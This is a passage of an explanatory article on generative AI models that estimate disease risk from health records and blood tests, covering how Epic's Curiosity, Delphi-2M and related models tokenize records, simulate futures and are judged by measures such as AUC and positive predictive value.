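# Generative models that predict diagnoses from blood tests and health records: reliability and safety

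## What are these models, and how far are they in use?

Generative models for health records are AI systems that take in a patient's medical history, often including blood tests, and generate a likely continuation or interpretation of it, such as a disease the patient may already have, one they may develop, or a treatment to consider. They use the same technique as chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some learn from millions of medical histories recorded as codes and generate further codes, while others learn mainly from text and answer in sentences. Many patients already ask chatbots about their test results. The largest model trained on coded histories is due to be added to hospital software in March 2027.

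### One patient, two kinds of output

A hypothetical 63-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure has had blood tests every year for five years. Over that time, her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, has fallen from 13.8 to 12.3 grams per decilitre, and her red cells have become slightly smaller. Her eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, has fallen from 82 to 63.

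The laboratory would probably flag none of this. It prints a reference range beside each result, usually the span that covers the middle 95% of results from healthy people. That range is roughly 12 to 15.5 for haemoglobin in women. Laboratories commonly use a fixed cut-off of 60 for eGFR instead. One healthy person in twenty falls outside a 95% range on any given test, so a long panel will often show an "abnormal" value in someone with nothing wrong. A patient can also lose a good deal of haemoglobin without leaving the range, as has happened here.

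Besides blood results, her electronic health record lists diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and visits, each with a date and mostly in coded form. It also stores doctors' notes, written in ordinary prose. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* that people also receive care at places whose records never reach the file, and that codes do not always match what happened to the patient.

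An event model, which learns from sequences of coded medical events, would take her coded entries in order and generate possible next events, such as a visit, a new prescription, a diagnosis or a hospital admission. Each run produces one trajectory, or simulated future, and the share of runs that contain an event is the model's estimate of its probability. The output might be a 31% risk of a diagnosis of moderate kidney disease within two years, 14% for iron-deficiency anaemia and 1% for bowel cancer. (The patient and these figures are invented.) The output would include no explanation, though a doctor could look through the individual trajectories.

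A language model, which learns mainly from text, would return a few paragraphs. These might describe the fall in both haemoglobin and red-cell size as consistent with early iron deficiency, and list slow bleeding from the bowel as a cause worth excluding in a woman of 63. They might also describe her kidney function as declining faster than age alone would explain, suggest a test of her iron stores and a urine test for protein, and mention a class of diabetes drugs that also slows kidney disease. A doctor would find all of this sensible, but the prose would be just as fluent if the model had misread a unit or overlooked a prescription.

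### Diagnosis, risk and treatment

These outputs are different kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence. "She is short of iron" is about the present, and a blood test can confirm or rule it out this week. "She has a 31% risk of kidney disease within two years" is about the future. Her outcome alone cannot prove it wrong, so testing it requires following many patients who received the same figure. "This drug would protect her kidneys" compares what would happen to her with the drug and without it, and only one of those outcomes can be observed.

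In practice, these categories overlap. Waxler and colleagues tested whether their event model could produce a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of candidate diseases that a doctor draws up when symptoms fit several. They chose two groups of diseases, nine of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts and nine rheumatic. At several dates in the year before each patient's diagnosis, the model estimated the patient's risk of every disease in the relevant group over the following 18 months. The resulting ranking predicts which diagnosis code a doctor will enter, which may not match the disease the patient has.

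Some tools also suggest treatments indirectly. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, offers Best Care Choices for My Patient. According to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026), it shows clinicians which treatments medically and demographically similar patients took, and what has worked for them. Comparing past patients this way doesn't require a generative model, but a doctor who sees that similar patients did better on one drug will naturally take that as advice.

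### The main examples

Epic also makes the largest of the event models, Curiosity, which Waxler and colleagues first described under the name Comet. The team, from Epic, Microsoft and Yale, trained it on 115 billion events from the records of 118 million patients. The data came from Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records to which hospitals using Epic's software contribute. Curiosity uses laboratory results, diagnoses, medications and procedures, and the team tested it on 78 tasks, from predicting the risk of stroke to predicting the length of a hospital stay. It sorts test values into bands, which the team acknowledges masks smaller changes, so a slow fall in haemoglobin like the one above could be partly hidden.

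Delphi-2M is the best-known academic counterpart. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running research cohort of British volunteers. It estimates rates for more than 1,000 diseases and can simulate a person's health for up to 20 years ahead. Its inputs are past diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol, but not blood tests. For the 63-year-old woman, they would include diabetes and high blood pressure but not her falling haemoglobin. Without blood tests, the team found, Delphi-2M predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a single blood marker of average blood sugar. They list blood tests among the first things to add.

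The language models are more familiar. Some are general chatbots with a health service attached, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Microsoft's Copilot Health. Others work inside hospital software, such as Epic's Art, which drafts text for clinicians, and Ask Emmie, which answers patients' questions from their own charts. A language model can take in the free-text notes that an event model leaves out, and it can answer questions nobody anticipated. But it has no built-in way of counting outcomes to support the numbers it gives. Shmatko and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that a language model would use a model like Delphi-2M whenever a reply needs a figure.

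### How to read an accuracy figure

When a model flags patients who may have a disease, its accuracy can be measured once doctors have established who has it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. A patient who has just been flagged needs a third figure, the positive predictive value, which is the probability that the flag is right. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the population that has the disease.

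If a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% were used on 10,000 patients at a prevalence of 2%, it would flag 180 of the 200 people with the disease and miss 20. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 9,800 people without the disease, or 490 people. Only 180 of the 670 flags would be right, a positive predictive value of 27%. Almost three in four flags would be wrong, even though most people would call the model very accurate. The table applies the same model to 10,000 patients at other levels of prevalence.

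| Prevalence | People with the disease | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 18 | 499 | 3% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

Screening a general population for new disease falls near the top of that table. Waxler and colleagues tested Curiosity on predicting the first appearance of six diseases within two years, and each disease occurred in fewer than 1.5% of patients.

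Epic supplies a model, already in use, that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in children. It is a conventional predictive model, not a generative one. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York facilities, of which 189 involved sepsis. The model caught 36% of those cases, about 68 children. Its positive predictive value was 3%, meaning that only 3% of its alerts were correct, which implies roughly 2,200 false alarms. Its negative predictive value was 99%, meaning that a child without an alert almost certainly did not have sepsis, but a model that never raised an alarm would do about as well on that measure because 99.9% of the visits did not involve sepsis.

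Performance also depends heavily on the threshold, the score at which the model raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, cites a simulation of software that detects blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. Such mix-ups were rare in the simulation, and the software's positive predictive value on one common blood panel ranged from 1% to 67% depending only on the threshold.

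Researchers therefore like the AUC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Curiosity's largest version reached 0.77 for readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital, which means it ranks about 77 of 100 such pairs correctly. Because the AUC always compares one patient with the outcome to one without, it doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. A model with a high AUC can therefore still produce mostly false alarms when the outcome is rare.

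The AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. It depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged, even if the original probabilities were correct and the new ones are too low. Calibration, for which statisticians have formal measures, is how well predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk will go on to have the outcome. Calibration matters most where doctors act on a fixed level of risk, such as when they offer a cholesterol-lowering drug to anyone above a certain chance of a heart attack or stroke.

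### How far use has gone

The event models are still used mostly by researchers. Shmatko and colleagues describe clinical uses of Delphi-2M, such as identifying people who should enter a screening programme early, as future possibilities. Curiosity is closer to clinical use. Epic opened it to the Cosmos research community in February 2026, according to Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026). At the company's users' meeting that August, chief executive Judy Faulkner said that twenty healthcare organisations were working to validate it. A colleague said that Epic plans to release it as part of its record software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

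The date is a plan, and Epic's plans sometimes take longer than a year. By Faulkner's count, of 167 projects that the company was tracking from the previous meeting, it had finished 84 on time, and 76 were still in progress and on track. The date still matters because Epic has 43.7% of the American market for record software in acute-care hospitals and intends to offer Curiosity to every organisation that contributes to Cosmos. Epic promises that each use of the model will be evaluated before it becomes part of daily work.

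Some clinicians already use language models to help explain test results to patients. At Memorial Hermann, a hospital group in Houston, a tool called Art drafts a plain-language explanation when a clinician reviews a laboratory or imaging result, and the clinician edits the draft before it goes to the patient. The group began a pilot in December 2025. Memorial Hermann (2026) announced that Art had helped its staff write more than 55,000 messages by September 2026. Patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about results when the clinician had started from a draft, and clinicians saved an average of nine seconds per comment. These are the hospital group's own figures, and they don't include the number of drafts that contained a mistake, which would be the most useful figure.

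Also in September 2026, OpenAI announced a connection that lets clinicians ask ChatGPT questions about a patient's Epic record, with UCSF Health in San Francisco as a pilot partner. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare* reports the company's own evaluation, in which physicians judged 99.1% of responses safe and 93% good or better for accuracy, across 4,363 ratings. About 39 ratings therefore did not judge the response safe. At that rate, a hospital group that asked such questions every day would get unsafe responses about a large number of patients.

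Patients are already using AI tools on their own. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, found in June that 29% of US adults use them for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. In an earlier KFF poll of 1,343 adults, from February and March 2026, 41% of those who use AI for health information had given a chatbot personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. That is 13% of all adults, or roughly 30 million people, and most of them said they worried about the privacy of what they had shared.

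The companies have since made uploading by hand less necessary. OpenAI opened a waiting list for a health service within ChatGPT in January 2026, and in July it began letting adults in the United States connect their medical records directly, on both free and paid accounts. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, a figure that is not limited to questions about test results. At the January launch, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) noted that the service was not intended to make formal diagnoses. But in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, those who consult chatbots about their health gave reasons that ranged from understanding laboratory results to making a diagnosis.

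## How does a model turn a patient's history into a probability?

Curiosity, Epic's event model, simulates a patient's future many times and counts how often a disease appears. Delphi-2M, which was trained on UK Biobank, instead calculates a rate for each disease. Both start from a health record that software has converted into a sequence of tokens, the units a model reads and generates, and neither can recover information that the conversion leaves out.

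### From record to tokens

Waxler and colleagues gave Curiosity a fixed vocabulary of 7,105 tokens. A patient's sequence starts with tokens for sex, race, age at the first visit and the calendar period in which the record begins, followed by events in time order. The table shows roughly how one visit by the hypothetical 63-year-old woman would look as tokens (the haemoglobin band is invented).

| In the record | Tokens in the sequence |
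|---|---|
| An office visit in internal medicine begins | start of office visit; internal medicine |
| Type 2 diabetes without complications, code E11.9 | E11; 9 |
| High blood pressure, code I10 | I10 |
| Haemoglobin of 12.3 | haemoglobin; band 3 |
| Prescription for metformin, code A10BA02 | A10; BA; 02 |
| The visit ends | end of office visit |
| A year passes | six months; six months |

The model represents each laboratory result with two tokens, one for the test and one for a band of values. For each test, Epic's team divided past results into ten bands, each holding a tenth of the results, and every test uses the same ten band tokens. Separate tokens represent gaps in time, from "1 to 5 minutes" up to six months, and longer gaps repeat the six-month token.

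A prescription token records the drug but not the dose, so a repeat order at twice the dose looks the same as the first. The sequence leaves out blood pressure readings and allergies. Diagnoses in the source data have a date but no time of day, so the team placed them at the start of the visit. In a one-day visit, a diagnosis can therefore appear in the sequence before the blood test that led to it.

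The model can take in 8,192 tokens at once. Many patients have longer records, and the software drops the oldest part of these, including the opening tokens for age and sex.

### Learning what comes next

Curiosity is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Its largest version has 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. At each position in a patient's sequence, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next in the record more probable. It does this by reducing a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to that token. The penalty is 0.69 if the probability was 50% and 4.61 if it was 1%.

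Epic's team started from random parameters rather than a model already trained on text. They trained the largest version on 1.7 trillion tokens, or about twelve passes through the training records. They never gave it a list of patients labelled by whether they had a stroke. Its predictions are therefore zero-shot, meaning that the model performs a task without training on labelled examples of that task. It must have learned to predict strokes by being trained to predict the next event in each record, whether that was a stroke, a cholesterol test or the end of a visit.

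### What the value bands hide

*Representation Before Training* (Lee, Solo and colleagues, 2026) uses potassium to show how sorting results into ten bands, each holding an equal number of results, can lose information. A normal result is between about 3.5 and 5.0 millimoles per litre. A result of 5.5 is slightly raised, and a doctor would usually repeat the test and check the patient's medicines. A result of 7.0 can stop the heart and needs emergency treatment. If the top tenth of results began at 4.9 (an invented but plausible figure), 5.5 and 7.0 would both fall in the top band, and the model would receive the same two tokens for each. Yet two healthy results of 4.0 and 4.2 might fall in different bands.

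This happens because equal-frequency bands are narrowest where results are most common, which for most tests is the normal range. Waxler and colleagues chose them partly to keep the band tokens about equally common, and acknowledge that they can put rare but important values in the same band. Later tokens may reveal the difference, since a potassium of 7.0 tends to lead to an urgent admission and repeat tests, but those tokens appear only after doctors have noticed the result.

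The loss also affects output. When Curiosity predicts a future laboratory value, it generates a band, and the software picks a random number from that band. Within the top band, the model cannot make 5.5 more likely than 7.0.

Lee and colleagues tested whether using more bands improves predictions. They trained 156 models on hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of records from a Boston hospital, and varied how they turned the records into tokens. Each model read the first 24 hours of a stay. The team then fitted a simple statistical model to the network's internal summary of those hours and used it to predict what would happen over the next 24. Using 20, 30 or 100 bands instead of ten gave no consistent improvement, and neither did anchoring the bands to the laboratory's reference range, with separate divisions below, within and above it. Two methods of feeding in the number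 itself as a continuous quantity made predictions worse in all eight groups of outcomes.

That result is weaker evidence about extreme values than it looks. For predicting hyperkalaemia (high potassium), Lee and colleagues excluded patients who had already crossed the threshold in the first 24 hours. This makes sense for a test of prediction, but it removes many of the patients whose results lose the most detail in the top band. Extreme results are also rare, so a model could handle them better without much change in its average performance over thousands of stays.

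Joining the test and the band in a single token, such as "potassium, band 10", did improve predictions. With ten bands, joined tokens gave statistically significant gains in six of the eight groups of outcomes. The largest gain was for the lowest heart rate over the following day, where the rank correlation between predicted and actual values rose from 0.45 to 0.69. Predictions got worse for only one of the 17 yes-or-no outcomes, hyperkalaemia, where the AUC fell by 0.023.

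*Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same advantage in records from a children's hospital in Toronto. Joined tokens did better on 73 of 74 prediction tasks and needed 39.5% less computation in training, though the average gain in AUC was only 0.008. To find the source of the gain, the researchers removed all the values and left only the names of tests and other events. The two layouts then performed equally well, and adding the values back improved only the models with joined tokens.

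This is probably because a separate band token has no fixed meaning. The top band means high blood sugar after glucose but poor kidney function after creatinine, so the model has to learn every such pairing from examples. Curiosity uses separate tokens, but it learned from 115 billion events, compared with 169 million in the Toronto records, and may have had enough examples to learn most of the pairings. Nobody has published a test of joined tokens at that scale, and neither tokenization study tested simulated futures.

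Guo and colleagues found that models with time tokens did slightly worse than models that received only the order of events, and Lee and colleagues found small gains from leaving the tokens out. But a model that simulates a patient's future needs more than the order of events, because a generated sequence with no dates can't show whether a stroke happened within two years.

### Counting simulated futures

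To estimate the 63-year-old woman's risk of a disease over two years, the software gives Curiosity her history and gets a probability for every possible next token. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process, usually for up to 2,000 tokens, to produce one trajectory. Each token that represents a time interval adds the geometric mean of its range to the elapsed time, so a token for "3 to 6 months" adds √(3 × 6), or about 4.2 months.

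The software then starts again from the same history. If k of n trajectories contain the disease within two years, the estimated risk is

p = k/n

The same set of trajectories can answer many other questions, such as how often she will visit an emergency department.

The drawback is that the answer depends partly on luck. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one set of simulations to another, is

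√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the risk that an unlimited number of simulations would give. Waxler and colleagues used 60 trajectories per patient to predict the first appearance of a disease. Suppose a patient's true risk is 1% and the model has learned it perfectly. The standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/60), or 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the risk itself.

The estimates are also coarse. With 60 trajectories, the smallest estimate above zero is 1/60, or 1.7%, so the model can't output 1%. If a patient's true risk is 1%, the probability that no trajectory contains the disease is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%. So 55% of such patients would receive an estimate of zero, 33% would receive 1.7%, and 12% would receive 3.3% or more. A clinic that investigated everyone with an estimated risk of at least 3% would call in that last group purely by chance.

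The table gives the same calculation for other risks, again with 60 trajectories and a model that is exactly right.

| True risk | Standard error (percentage points) | Patients given a risk of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 94% |
| 1% | 1.3 | 55% |
| 5% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 20% | 5.2 | almost none |

This is tolerable for a common outcome, such as readmission to hospital, but it matters much more for new cancers, where most patients have a low risk and the model is meant to find the few whose risk is several times higher. The 1% risk of bowel cancer in the woman's hypothetical results would have required at least 100 trajectories.

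Halving the standard error takes four times as many simulated trajectories. For a patient with a 1% risk, reducing the error to 0.1 percentage points would take 9,900 trajectories. Waxler and colleagues found that performance rose with the number of trajectories and began to level off at around 64. Predictions of new diseases were the most sensitive to this number. The researchers suggest that using too few trajectories may be one reason why Curiosity had a lower AUC than conventional models for most new diseases.

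In practice the calculation differs slightly from k/n because some trajectories run out of tokens before the two-year mark. The software keeps such a trajectory if the disease has already appeared and otherwise discards it, because the disease might have appeared in the missing part. This rule probably affects patients with the busiest records most, since their simulated events use up the tokens soonest. For new diseases, the team reran unfinished simulations up to twice to reduce the problem.

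Simulating more trajectories reduces only the noise that simulation adds. With unlimited trajectories, the estimate would exactly match the model's own probability, which could still be wrong.

### A rate for each disease

Delphi-2M avoids much of this noise because it can calculate a short-term risk without simulating anything. Shmatko and colleagues built it from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but replaced GPT-2's encoding of each token's position in the text with the person's age in days at each diagnosis. The age is encoded using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, so the model can distinguish two diagnoses a week apart from the same two diagnoses ten years apart without any time tokens between them. The model has 2.2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

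It also differs from Curiosity in its output, which after each token is a daily rate for every disease in its vocabulary and for death. Shmatko and colleagues treat each disease as having a random waiting time, and the one with the shortest wait happens next. They assume that each waiting time follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of the event on any given day stays the same until something changes.

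If disease A has a rate of 0.0001 per day and disease B a rate of 0.0003, and no others are possible, the chance that A comes first is 0.0001/0.0004, or 25%. The average wait for whichever comes first is 1/0.0004, or 2,500 days. Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the disease that came next and for getting the wait wrong.

A rate λ per day becomes a risk over t days through the formula

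risk = 1 − exp(−λt)

For disease A, λt over one year is 0.0001 × 365.25, or about 0.037, which gives a risk of 3.6%. Over ten years the risk is 30.6%. Multiplying the rate by the number of days would give 36.5%, which is too high because it keeps counting people who have already developed the disease. The rate can take any positive value, so the formula can distinguish a person with a risk of 0.02% from one with a risk of 0.2%. Counting how many of 60 trajectories include the disease would almost always give zero for both.

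The formula's weak point is that it assumes a constant rate. Disease rates rise with age, and a healthy person may go decades without a diagnosis that would cause the model to update its rates. Shmatko and colleagues therefore added "no event" tokens at random ages, on average one every five years, so that the model updates its rates even when there is no new diagnosis. A user can also insert one at any age to obtain the risk at that point. The formula also ignores the possibility that the person dies of something else first, which has little effect on the result over one year but a large effect over twenty.

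Longer forecasts need simulation. The software draws a random waiting time for every disease, keeps the shortest, adds that disease to the history and calculates a new set of rates. This reintroduces sampling error. In one test, Shmatko and colleagues simulated a single future from age 60 for each of more than 63,000 people. One simulation per person is enough to compare disease rates across a population, but not to estimate any one person's risk.

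UK Biobank measured body mass and asked about smoking and alcohol when people joined. Only living people can join, so all deaths in the data come after these entries, and a model could have learned that being weighed raises the risk of dying. To break this link, the team randomly moved the dates of the entries, by anything from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They note that this probably also weakens the true effects of smoking, alcohol and weight in the model.

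### Getting more from each simulation

Models like Curiosity also calculate the probability of an outcome at every step of a simulation. Counting ignores those probabilities and records only whether the random draw produced the outcome. In *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026) propose two ways to use them, partly to reduce computing time. When they reproduced one published simulation study, generating the futures took more than 1,500 hours on A100 graphics processors, specialised chips for AI.

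The first method, SCOPE, takes the probability at each step of a trajectory that the outcome comes next, and adds these probabilities up until the outcome occurs or the period ends. Suppose a trajectory has three steps, with probabilities of 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%, and the outcome never occurs. SCOPE scores this trajectory as 1.0%, whereas counting occurrences of the outcome scores it as zero. The final estimate is the average score over all trajectories.

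This gives the right answer on average because its errors cancel. At a step where the outcome has probability p, SCOPE adds p whether or not the outcome then occurs. This is p too high if the outcome does not occur, which has probability 1 − p, and 1 − p too low if it does, which has probability p. Weighted by probability, both errors are p(1 − p), in opposite directions.

However, the sum can exceed 100%. A trajectory with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% at three steps would score 120% if the outcome did not occur before the third step. Capping the score at 100% would make it a valid probability but would also undo the cancellation.

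REACH, the second method, solves this by forbidding the outcome during the simulation. The software sets its probability to zero at each draw, but keeps a note of what that probability would have been. It then calculates the chance that the outcome would have occurred at least once:

risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₜ)

For the high-risk trajectory this gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 79%. The calculation resembles Delphi-2M's formula but uses separate steps instead of continuous time. Solo and colleagues prove that, for the same number of trajectories, the REACH estimate never varies more than a simple count or SCOPE does. But the software has to regenerate part of every trajectory in which the outcome occurred, separately for each outcome. This takes the least computation when the outcome is rare, which is also when counting works worst.

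The team tested both methods on 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV and 10 of those at the University of Chicago's hospital. They measured how many tokens each method had to generate to stay within 0.01 of the AUC that counting achieved with 100 trajectories. The median reduction in tokens was 2.5-fold to 3.4-fold, depending on the method and the hospital. For two rare outcomes in MIMIC-IV, severely high sodium and very low potassium, the reduction was more than 80-fold.

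Neither method needed fewer tokens than counting to predict admission to intensive care in MIMIC-IV. Solo and colleagues explain that doctors decide on these admissions and that earlier events in the trajectory usually indicate the decision, so the step-by-step probabilities add little. SCOPE also needed slightly more tokens than counting to predict mechanical ventilation at both hospitals.

Both methods require the outcome to be a single token. In Curiosity's tests, a disease was a list of diagnosis codes, each made of up to three tokens, and a code counted only if it appeared in certain kinds of visit. Epic would have to add special marker tokens to its records before using either method for those tasks.

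### Asking the question directly

The model in *EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) returns a probability in one step, without simulation. Its input is a patient's history and a question in a fixed format, which names an event and a period. The question might be whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. It can also be conditional, such as how likely the patient is to be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, given that they leave alive.

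To train the model, the team took millions of points in past records and attached randomly chosen periods and conditions to them. The rest of each record showed what had happened next, which provided the correct answers. For every period, the model had to give a separate probability that each event in its vocabulary would occur. Curiosity, by contrast, is trained to predict which event comes immediately next.

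Chandak and colleagues compared EveryQuery with a simulation model on three collections of hospital records. They report that EveryQuery's AUC was on average 14.3% higher in MIMIC-IV and 12.7% higher at a large academic medical centre. On the third and smallest collection, the difference was not statistically significant. In the two larger collections, EveryQuery's advantage grew as outcomes became rarer, and it needed about 582 times less computation per question.

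However, the simulation model had only 20 trajectories per patient. With 20, even a perfect model would estimate a risk of zero for 82% of patients whose true risk is 1%, so some of the gain probably reflects too few simulations. The team did not test EveryQuery against SCOPE, REACH or Curiosity. A comparison with a few hundred trajectories per patient, or with REACH, would show how much of the advantage comes from the new kind of training.

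EveryQuery also did worse than simulation on some common events. Among general outpatients at the academic centre, its AUC was 0.73 for an emergency visit within a year, against 0.82 for simulation. For another outpatient visit, its AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance, against 0.72. It did better on death within a year, at 0.92 against 0.86. A hospital forecasting demand for appointments might therefore still prefer simulation, even if its doctors preferred EveryQuery for rare diseases.

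Separate answers can also contradict one another. A patient's risk of a disease within two years can't be lower than the risk within one year. Counting events in a set of complete trajectories always meets this requirement, but EveryQuery isn't guaranteed to. Chandak and colleagues checked its answers over successively longer periods. The probabilities never fell by more than a small tolerance for 98.5% of patient-and-event pairs in MIMIC-IV, but for only 87.5% in the smallest collection. EveryQuery also produces no trajectories that a doctor could look through to find out why two answers conflict.

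## How accurate are the predictions, and is it disease that they predict?

Event models rank patients by risk about as well as some of the risk scores doctors already use, though a single blood test predicts diabetes better than Delphi-2M does. Researchers measure accuracy against diagnosis codes, and a code usually enters a record only after someone has looked for the disease. A model can therefore score well partly because the record shows that a doctor was already worried.

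### Delphi-2M against existing scores

Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M on 100,639 UK Biobank participants whose records they left out of the training data. For each disease, they compared people of the same sex and similar age, since a model could otherwise get a high AUC just by ranking old people above young ones. The average AUC across diseases was about 0.76, and it was above 0.5, the level of chance, for 97% of diagnoses. The AUC for death was 0.97.

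These figures are for the next event in the record, which may be only days away. The team points out that such predictions often follow from an acute illness, or from doctors refining a diagnosis over weeks or months. For predictions ten years ahead, the average AUC was 0.70. In another test, the team gave the model records up to the middle of 2020 and counted only diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022, leaving a one-year gap. The average was 0.69, and slightly lower in Danish records. The tests cover different people and diagnoses, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that records from the last months before a diagnosis contribute a good deal to the AUC of 0.76.

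Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the scores doctors routinely use, and it predicted death better than such scores. As mentioned earlier, it predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, both for the next event and over periods of up to two years. That comparison somewhat favours HbA1c, because doctors also use it to diagnose diabetes, so someone just under the cut-off is almost by definition close to a diagnosis. Across 410 diagnoses, Delphi-2M's AUC was generally higher than that of a machine-learning model that uses 67 biological markers. Past illness seems to be a good general predictor of future illness, but it can't replace a test that measures the disease in question.

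When Shmatko and colleagues simulated one future for each person from age 60, only 17% of the diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% using age and sex alone. After twenty years, the model's figure was below 14%. They say that chance strongly influences the predictions and that a range of outcomes is possible for any one person. For some diseases, such as asthma, the model gave people of the same age and sex much the same risk, so it added little to the population average.

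### Curiosity against models built for one task

For each task, Waxler and colleagues trained several conventional models on labelled examples of that task alone and compared Curiosity with the best one. Curiosity had no labelled examples, yet its largest version predicted readmission within 30 days with an AUC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best conventional model. The results for new and worsening disease were mixed.

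| Task | AUC of Curiosity's largest version against the best task-specific model |
|---|---|
| Complications in patients starting a new drug for type 2 diabetes | Higher on most tasks |
| Sudden worsening of five chronic conditions, such as asthma | Higher on four of five |
| Complications in patients treated for high blood pressure | Equal or higher on six of ten |
| Disease in patients treated for high cholesterol | Lower on every task |
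| First appearance of six diseases in the general population | Higher on one of six |

Waxler and colleagues can't yet explain the results for high cholesterol. The AUCs were respectable. Curiosity reached 0.93 for predicting a diagnosis of chronic heart failure within a year, but a model trained only for that task did better. Curiosity tended to do best with patients who were already ill and worst with the general population, the group a screening programme would use it on.

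The comparison is also limited because Epic's team built both Curiosity and the models it was compared against. A hospital choosing between them would want to see Curiosity tested against the best existing score for each disease, tuned by people with an interest in that score performing well.

### Why two measures disagree about rare disease

Curiosity did worse on AUC for five of the six new diseases, but better on the area under the precision-recall curve for all six. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall for sensitivity. The area is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the model finds more of the cases. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than chance scores the prevalence, which is 0.01 for a disease that affects 1% of people.

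Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 will develop a disease. Two hypothetical models each put some people in a high-risk group and give everyone else the same low score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the high-risk group | 100 | 2,500 |
| Future cases among them | 30 | 80 |
| Precision in that group | 30% | 3.2% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.10 | 0.03 |

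When a model gives only two possible scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Model B finds 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 2,420 people. Those people are only a quarter of the 9,900 who stay healthy, so its specificity is 76% and its AUC is 0.78. But they outnumber the 80 cases it finds by thirty to one, so its precision is only about 3%. Model A misses 70 cases and so has a poor AUC, but almost a third of its flags are right.

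Curiosity probably resembles model A. Because it simulates only 60 futures per patient, many low-risk patients tie at a predicted risk of zero. The AUC counts each tied pair as half right, so having many ties lowers it. The ties have little effect on precision among the patients with the highest predicted risk. More simulations would reduce the number of ties.

Which measure matters depends on how the model will be used. Model A is better for a clinic that can investigate only 100 people. Model B would be safer if doctors meant to reassure everyone with a low score, since it leaves 20 future cases in that group instead of 70. Neither result for Curiosity is very firm, because the model was tested on about 5,000 patients for each disease, and fewer than 1.5% of them (fewer than 75 people) developed it.

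Redekop, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer*, tested a model from the University of California, Los Angeles that predicts medical events. The model found more cases when the team considered the 20 most likely events at each step instead of only the most likely one. For heart failure within three months, the share of cases found rose from 6% to 54%, but the share of healthy people wrongly flagged rose from 0.2% to 10%. For liver cancer, the model with 20 events found 46% of cases and wrongly flagged 1.9% of other people, which the team considers promising for screening. But if one person in 1,000 were about to receive that diagnosis, a high estimate for the general population, screening 100,000 people would produce 46 correct flags and about 1,860 false ones.

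### Insurance claims and repeated blood tests

ReClaim's training data cover more patients than Curiosity's but include less information about each. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, trained it on 43.8 billion events from the insurance claims of more than 200 million enrolments in the United States. Claims record a patient's diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs across hospitals for as long as the insurance lasts, but they contain no laboratory results.

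ReClaim predicted 1,208 diseases at least a year ahead with an average AUC of 0.756, compared with 0.694 for Delphi and 0.663 for models that combine many small decision trees, one model per disease. It beat Delphi on 92% of the diseases. On data from 2023 onwards, after the training period, ReClaim's average fell to 0.679. The decision-tree models fell to 0.504 on the same data, which is no better than chance. Something had gone badly wrong with them by then, so ReClaim's lead over them is little evidence of its own accuracy. Its lead over Delphi, 0.679 to 0.630, is more informative.

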